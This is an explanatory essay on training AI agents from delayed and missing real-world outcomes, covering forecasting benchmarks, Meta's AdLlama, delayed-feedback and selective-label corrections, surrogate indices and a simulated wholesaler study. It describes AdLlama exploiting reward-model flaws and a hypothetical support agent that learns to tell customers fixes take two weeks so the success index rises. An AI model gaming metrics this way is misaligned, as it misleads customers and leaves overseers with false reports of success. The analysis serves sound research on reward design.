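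Comparing two forecasters also takes many outcomes. Suppose one agent calls 60% of yes-or-no questions correctly and another calls 65%. If their errors are independent, the weaker agent will be right on about 45% of the questions where only one is right. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each agent needs to answer about 1,470 questions. If both answer the same questions and only one is right on 20% of them, about 620 are enough. Small errors in probability are harder to detect. An agent that says 60% when events happen 65% of the time has a Brier score only 0.0025 worse than one that says 65%, and detecting that difference takes nearly 2,900 shared questions.

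Developers can get more training tasks from each outcome by asking the same question on several dates. Ye and colleagues turned 1,028 events into 3,965 forecasting tasks, with more news available at each later date. Training on them raised the accuracy of GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, from 41.6% to 50.5% on new questions, many of which had several possible answers. Using several dates worked better than using one, and the model improved both at finding evidence and at turning it into probabilities. But all the forecasts for an event are scored against the same outcome, so if that outcome was a fluke, it distorts all their scores.

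### Which questions get asked, and who settles them

Questions that resolve quickly dominate the training data. FutureWorld uses next-day events, and the forecasts that Afifi and colleagues collected were 7 to 90 days ahead. Replay doesn't allow much longer forecasts, because both the forecast date and the outcome must come after the model's training data end. A model whose data ended a year ago can get feedback only on forecasts up to a year ahead. Skill at short forecasts may not carry over to longer ones, since conditions usually change little from one day to the next.

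People also tend to write forecasting questions whose answers they can check. A typical question in a Metaculus tournament was whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by a certain date. People rarely write questions about whether the listing was a good idea, because that has no agreed answer. Politics made up 40% of the training questions in *Do Your Own Research*, and cryptocurrency and finance another 34%. Adding more questions doesn't necessarily help. In *Curating the Future*, training directly on questions generated from the news made models worse, and the questions became useful for training only after careful selection.

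Questions about the same event are correlated. If a developer has ten questions on each of 100 elections, and each set of ten depends on who wins, the evidence is closer to 100 outcomes than to 1,000. Ye and colleagues account for this by grouping forecasts by event when calculating margins of error, and FutureWorld removes near-duplicates.

Finally, someone has to decide how each question resolved. One Polymarket question in the 2025 study asked whether Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, and the answer may depend on whether "Ukrainian" counts. In the question about Iran, people could disagree about whether a phone call or a meeting between deputies counts as a diplomatic meeting. The written rules may settle such cases, but then the agent is partly forecasting how someone will read the rules. Metaculus can annul a faulty question, and it left annulled questions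 out of its comparison of AI systems with people. Excluding them avoids some wrong labels but also removes the messier events.

Automated resolution has a similar weakness. *Future-as-Label* used a Gemini model to decide each outcome from later news, without showing it the forecasts, and discarded unclear cases. It argues that the model's mistakes only add noise, but some could be systematic. If the model answered no whenever it found no report of an event, training would lower the predicted probabilities of events that newspapers seldom cover.

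### AI systems and skilled human forecasters

The latest comparison is Metaculus's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December. A team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference far from statistically significant (*p* = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Professionals still took the top four places in the individual rankings.

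These results can't establish that the two teams are equal. The spring comparison used 99 questions, and Metaculus gives a 95% confidence interval from a human lead of 4.87 points to an AI lead of 2.37.

A second comparison, ForecastBench, produced a similar result but has a weaker human baseline. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and used a statistical adjustment to compare them with newer AI forecasts. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing improving systems with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, but its objection is sound. The institute had acknowledged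 the problem and planned to collect new human forecasts in the autumn. ForecastBench also gives entrants the market price on some questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculated that 442 of the 527 entrants had done worse than that price and that none had clearly beaten it.

Training on outcomes probably explains little of the progress in these tournaments. A system from the company Mantic beat most professionals in a Metaculus competition in autumn 2025 without any such training. In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, Mantic attributes the general trend to better off-the-shelf models and better programs for gathering evidence. The winner of the spring 2026 tournament also combined several research tools with commercial models. Metaculus ran simple systems of its own, all with the same prompt. None reached the top ten that spring, though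 at least one had in every earlier tournament for which Metaculus gives rankings, which suggests that the program around the model had come to matter more. The evidence is incomplete, because companies don't always disclose how they trained their models. One ForecastBench entrant, Torchcast, uses some models that it trained itself.

Mantic's later experiment suggests that outcome training could contribute more. The company trained an open model, gpt-oss-120b, on about 10,000 replayed questions. The model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, marginally above Gemini 3 Pro's, on Metaculus's scale, where answering 50% every time earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Without Mantic's research or forecasting tools, the gain was only about 3 points. The trained model's errors also differed from those of most leading models. In the best combination of five forecasts that Mantic found, two came from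 the trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

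## Ad clicks and purchases: learning from late and missing outcomes

A forecasting question resolves on a set date, but a purchase may follow an online ad by a minute or a month. Until the customer buys, the seller can't tell whether they are still deciding or have lost interest. Advertisers had to learn from late and missing outcomes long before anyone trained language models on them. Their methods suit any agent whose results arrive weeks after the work, or arrive for only some of it.

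### An ad writer trained on clicks

Meta offers advertisers on Facebook a tool that uses a language model to suggest variations of their ad text. The advertiser chooses up to five versions to run. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained AdLlama, a model for this tool, on ads' click-through rates, meaning the share of displays that lead to a click. AdLlama isn't an agent, because it only writes short texts, but its reward comes from what thousands of people did when they saw an ad.

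1. Before the tool existed, many advertisers had tested several human-written texts for the same ad. Meta took texts that Facebook had shown at least 2,000 times and formed about 7 million pairs in which only the main text differed.
2. It trained a reward model to predict which text in a pair had the higher click rate.
3. It used reinforcement learning to make a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model write texts that the reward model scored highly, with penalties for long texts and for straying too far from the model it started with.

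On new pairs, the reward model picked the text with more clicks only 57% of the time, partly because clicks are noisy. If two texts have true click rates of 3.0% and 3.3% and Facebook shows each one 2,000 times, the worse text will get more clicks about 29% of the time. But the reward model also had faults that AdLlama could exploit. After enough training, the scores kept rising while the texts became repetitive or irrelevant. Jiang and colleagues chose an earlier version of AdLlama using a second reward model, trained on separate data, and a small number of human comparisons.

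Meta then ran a ten-week trial in early 2024 with 34,849 US advertisers. Half, chosen at random, got AdLlama, and the rest got a Llama 2 model trained only to imitate sample rewrites. AdLlama raised advertisers' click rates from about 3.1% to 3.3%, a relative gain of 6.7% (*p* = 0.03). The published standard error implies a 95% confidence interval for the relative gain of roughly 0.7% to 13%, so the gain is probably real but could be small.

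Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more ad variations, though no more ads. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions. Because Meta's delivery system favours the versions that perform best, some of the gain in the main result could come from having more versions to choose from, even if the average text was no better.

The trial measured clicks, which Jiang and colleagues call a proxy for purchases. They used clicks because purchases are so rare that the purchase rate is much noisier. If 3% of displays lead to a click and 2% of those clicks lead to a purchase, detecting the same relative gain would take about 50 times as many displays for purchases as for clicks. Clicks provide a quicker label, but a text can attract curious people who never buy. Even a purchase doesn't show that the customer benefited, as Liang and colleagues found when a chatbot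 talked people into products that lacked what they needed.

### Successes that haven't arrived yet

A developer who wants to train on purchases has to decide how long to wait. Waiting a month means learning from month-old behaviour, but counting everyone who hasn't bought by day ten as a failure mislabels anyone who buys later. Olivier Chapelle's *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014) deals with this by fitting two models together. One predicts whether a user will ever buy, and the other predicts how long a buyer will take.

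Chapelle's delay model is exponential, meaning that a buyer who hasn't bought yet is equally likely to do so on any given day, however long they have already taken. If *p* is the eventual success rate and *m* the mean delay, the share of successes visible after time *t* is

*p*(1 − e^(−*t*/*m*)).

Suppose method A succeeds 30% of the time, with a mean delay of 40 days, and method B succeeds 20% of the time, with a mean delay of 5 days. The methods could be two ads or two versions of an agent that reports security flaws.

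| Days since the attempts | Successes recorded for A | Successes recorded for B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.6% | 17.3% |
| 30 | 15.8% | 20.0% |
| 44 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 90 | 26.8% | 20.0% |
| Eventually | 30.0% | 20.0% |

At day 10, the worse method seems more than twice as good, and it stays ahead for six weeks. A developer who updates an agent on such records every few days will train it to favor quick successes.

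The developer can correct each recorded rate by dividing it by the share of successes that should have arrived by then. For A that share is 1 − e^(−10/40), or 22.1%, and dividing 6.6% by 22.1% gives the true rate of 30%. For B the share is 86.5%, and the corrected rate is 20%. The division also magnifies the noise. With 1,000 attempts, A's corrected rate has a 95% confidence interval from about 23% to 37%, even if the developer knows the mean delay exactly.

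Usually the developer has to estimate the delay too, and the successes recorded so far make it look too short because the quick ones arrive first. A's successes in the first ten days took 4.8 days on average, although its true mean delay is 40 days. A developer who used 4.8 as the mean would correct A's rate only to 7.6%. Fitting the full delay model avoids that mistake, but ten days of data give a poor estimate of a 40-day delay. A method that succeeds about 56% of the time after a mean of 80 days would have produced nearly the same record by day 10. The developer needs some attempts old enough that almost all their successes have arrived.

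Chapelle's approach can also help to label single attempts. Under the exponential model, the chance that an attempt with no success by time *t* will still succeed is

*p*e^(−*t*/*m*) / (1 − *p*(1 − e^(−*t*/*m*))).

At day 10 this is 25% for A and 3% for B. It is reasonable to treat B's silent attempts as failures, but A's are still mostly undecided and should be left out or given partial weight. *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback* (Yasui and Fujita, 2020) reweights the training examples to make up for late purchases. This method did better than the existing one on past data and in live use.

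All this depends on the delay. *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback* (Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues, 2021) found that delays in Google's advertising data differ by advertiser, change over time, often don't fit any standard curve and are sometimes very long. Suppose 60% of purchases come on the first day and the rest come over a month. An exponential curve that matches the first day puts 99% of purchases within the first five days, so a model using it would treat many slow buyers as people who will never buy. *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* (2018) drops the exponential assumption, but a more flexible curve needs more data and still can't predict delays longer than any in that data.

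An agent can also change the delay. If a new version takes on harder tasks, its results may take longer to arrive, and a correction based on the old version's delays will underrate it. The people who judge the work can affect the delay too, for example when a client receives so many bug reports that it takes longer to rule on them.

### Attempts that never get a label

Waiting doesn't help if nobody ever judges the attempt. Facebook users can click on a text by AdLlama only if an advertiser chose to run it, and a maintainer can reject a patch only if somebody submitted it. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in a 2017 paper, using bail as their example. A court finds out whether a defendant will return for trial only if the judge releases them, so outcomes are known only for defendants whom judges considered safe.

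D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering missing outcomes at a company that wanted software to approve small loans. When a human officer approved a loan that the software would have refused, the repayment record showed which decision was right. But when the officer refused a loan, it was never made, so there was no repayment record to show whether the software would have been right to approve it.

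Suppose officers refused 100 of the 500 applicants the software would approve, and 40 of the other 400 defaulted. The default rate among all 500 could be anywhere from 8%, if all 100 would have repaid, to 28%, if none would have, and more data of the same kind wouldn't narrow that range.

A standard remedy is to weight each label by the inverse of its chance of being collected. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 patches, 500 for easy bugs and 500 for hard ones. Users submit 80% of the easy patches and 10% of the hard ones to maintainers, who judge every patch they receive.

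| | Written | Submitted | Accepted | Weight | Weighted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy bugs | 500 | 400 | 360 | 1/0.8 = 1.25 | 450 |
| Hard bugs | 500 | 50 | 20 | 1/0.1 = 10 | 200 |
| All | 1,000 | 450 | 380 | | 650 |

Maintainers accepted 84% of the patches they saw but would have accepted only 65% of all the patches the agent wrote. Weighting recovers the 65% because each hard patch that reached a maintainer also represents nine that didn't.

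This works only if no relevant factor other than the recorded difficulty affects which patches users submit. If users run each hard patch first and submit only the ones that work, the 50 submitted patches are better than the 450 they represent, and the estimate is too high. Every kind of attempt must also have some chance of getting a label. If users submit no hard patches, the weight would be 1/0, and the agent's true success rate could be anywhere from 45% to 95%. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that the second condition rarely holds where experts decide, because experts agree on the clearest cases. If every judge detains a certain kind of defendant, the records can't show whether detaining them is right. Cursor's early training had the same problem because it discarded every broken tool call, leaving no labelled ones to weight.

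The developer can estimate the missing outcomes by having a random sample of those attempts judged. If paid reviewers assess 50 of the 500 unsubmitted hard patches and accept 20, the estimate for all 1,000 becomes 65%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 58% to 72%. The sample has to be random because reviewers who pick the patches that look interesting create another selected sample.

Random audits are most valuable when ordinary labels are scarce. *Delay Complexity Dimension* (Gaikwad, 2026) analyses a model that learns from *n* attempts, of which a share *q* get labels in time. Apart from constant factors, the useful amount of data is *nq*, and *B* randomly chosen audits raise it to *nq* + *B*. With 10,000 attempts and labels for 5% of them, 500 audits would double the useful data. The proof assumes that the probability of success is known for every attempt whose label is missing.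 No developer has those probabilities, so the formula is only a rough guide.

No reviewer can supply the missing outcome of a loan, a click or a bail decision, so somebody has to try the doubtful option to find out. The lender loses money on some of the loans, and a security agent that sends uncertain findings to clients damages its reputation and wastes their time. Nobody should release defendants at random to improve a data set. But where mistakes do little harm, some exploration is worthwhile, so that an agent can recover after wrongly giving up on a kind of task.

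D'Amour also explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues that makes some comparisons possible without the missing labels. Suppose a developer randomly assigns a security agent's projects to two filters that decide which findings to submit. Clients confirm 60 real flaws from the first group and 50 from the second. Because the assignment was random, the agent found about the same number of real flaws in each group, so the second filter must have withheld about ten more than the first, even though nobody inspected the withheld findings. The developer still doesn't know how many real flaws the two filters withheld in total. Meta's randomized trial similarly compared results across all of each advertiser's ads, including those the advertisers wrote themselves, so its result doesn't depend on guessing how the rejected suggestions would have done.

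### Predicting late outcomes from early ones

Economists often study outcomes that take years to appear, such as the effect of job training on earnings. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several early measures into a prediction of the late outcome. The method needs an older dataset with both the early measures and the late outcome, and a new experiment with only the early measures so far. Each person's *surrogate index* is the average late outcome among people in the older data with the same early measures and background. The estimated effect of a change is the difference in the average index between people who got the change and people who didn't.

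The estimate is correct under three assumptions:

- *Unconfoundedness*: after accounting for people's background, nothing that affects the results also decides who gets the change. Random assignment guarantees this.
- *Surrogacy*: once the early measures are known, whether a person got the change tells us nothing more about the late outcome. The early measures must therefore carry the whole effect.
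- *Comparability*: the early measures predict the late outcome in the same way in both sets of data.

The new experiment can't test the last two, because its late outcomes are missing. Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job training programme with nine years of records. They set aside the later results at one site and predicted them from the first six quarters, using the relationship between early and later results at three other sites. The prediction came close to the real long-term effect on employment. Its standard error was 35% smaller than that of the direct measurement, because the index leaves out chance events in the later years.

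Their discussion of advertising shows how the method can fail. In an example with invented numbers, past data show that each click adds 0.01 purchases and each minute on the seller's website adds 0.03. A click usually brings 20 seconds on the site, so an index based on clicks alone would count each click as 0.02 purchases. A new ad then draws 300 extra clicks through a misleading headline, and the visitors leave at once and buy nothing. The clicks-only index predicts six extra purchases. An index with both measures predicts three, which is closer but still wrong. Using several early measures makes it harder, though not impossible, for a change to raise the index without raising the outcome.

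The index can also mislead when a change is made in good faith. Keen customers click more and stay longer whatever the company does, so past data exaggerate how much an extra click adds to retention. According to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024), a change can therefore raise early engagement and the predicted long-term result while making customers more likely to leave.

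*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts, including staff from 15 online platforms. Most of them thought that early and late effects rarely have opposite signs in ordinary product tests, and that it is often hard to find a better predictor than the early value of the measure of interest. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) found that conclusions from a surrogate index based on 14 days of Netflix data matched those from 63 days of data about 95% of the time. The index still missed at least a fifth of the changes that the longer data would have supported. Overall agreement is probably so high because most tests find no clear effect at either point.

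### Training an agent on the prediction

Those product tests mostly assess changes that people made for some other reason, whereas training an agent on the index reinforces whatever raises it. Suppose past records of a support agent show that it had solved the problem for 90% of customers who didn't write again within a week, and for 30% of those who did. Half the customers write again, so the index and the true success rate are both 60%. Training then teaches the agent to tell people that a fix will take two weeks. Now 90% of customers stay silent for the first week, and the index rises to 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84%. The agent still solves only 60% of the problems, but the index overstates its success because many customers are silent only while they wait for the promised fix.

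This breaks what Athey and colleagues call comparability, because silence no longer predicts the same outcomes as it did in the old data. It is another case of Goodhart's law, except that the true outcome will eventually arrive and reveal the error, possibly after the agent has served thousands of customers.

People have made the same mistake without any AI. An expert in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop described "metric gaming", in which a team notices that people who are active after 7 days tend to be active after 60, and starts sending notifications every 7 days. Facebook ran an experiment in which a random group of users saw feeds without some of the usual quality controls, including those against clickbait. After a month these users were more active by most measures, so a model trained on those results would have learned to show more clickbait. After two years they were less active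 than everyone else.

Optimizing for a predicted outcome can work if the options are limited. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used a surrogate index to decide which customers to target, then compared the results with actual revenue over 18 months. The index estimated the true effect on revenue well, whereas a policy trained directly on revenue from the first one to six months did no better than the company's existing practice. The index-based policy could only choose who received a given offer, but a language model can write new kinds of messages that raise the index without raising revenue.

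A developer who trains an agent on an index therefore needs to keep collecting late outcomes for a random sample of the agent's work, and to refit the index or stop training when the index and those outcomes diverge. Sigerson and colleagues recommend that platforms run at least a few long experiments for the same reason, and warn that an index may hold only for changes similar to those used to build it. If an agent changes every five hours, as Composer does, even a good index may go out of date before the late outcomes arrive.

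### Delayed consequences in a simulated business

The evidence for these methods comes from ads, loans, job training and product tests, and hardly any of it involves language-model agents. Sigerson and colleagues suggest that the same problem may arise when a company changes a chatbot's model or instructions, but they don't give an example. FutureWorld used none of these methods to handle its missing answers.

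Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026), in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, study the related problem of whether agents can handle late and missing outcomes in their own work. Their agents buy fruit and vegetables for a simulated wholesaler over 90 days. If a shelf is empty, the sales records don't show what customers would have bought. A restaurant that receives a short delivery may order less in the following weeks.

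Of 16 models, only three earned more on average than a fixed buying rule, which made $6,412 per quarter. GPT-6 Astra did best, with $7,749. The rule estimates demand from the past 14 days of sales and adjusts for the hours when shelves were empty, which is a simple correction for missing labels. It also kept more stock than the models did, which may matter more than the correction.

The agents often noticed a problem without acting on it. Across nine of the models, customers reacted to short deliveries in 323 quarters. The models linked the falling orders to their own shortfalls in 69 of these, and in only 12 did they also protect all the customers within three days of writing this down. GPT-6 Astra recorded that broccoli had sold out seven days in a row, but it kept ordering too little and was out of stock on nine of the next ten days.

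Bansal and colleagues also tried to train an open model, Qwen3.8-27B. Optimizing a daily proxy for restocking single products raised the proxy but lowered the 90-day results. They then had the model continue from saved points in other agents' quarters, so that it practised on situations with real consequences later in the simulation. On a business it hadn't seen, the share of quarters with losses above $10,000 fell from 25% to 8%. Average profit rose by $1,489, but the standard error was $1,133, so this could be chance.

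A simulator can supply labels that a real business never gets. In 50 cases, GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol had written that it should order more of a product that kept selling out, but it rarely did so. Bansal and colleagues replayed these quarters with the orders placed, and the results improved by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales. A real wholesaler can't replay a quarter. To measure the demand it misses when products sell out, it would have to overstock some products at random, and some of the extra stock would spoil.
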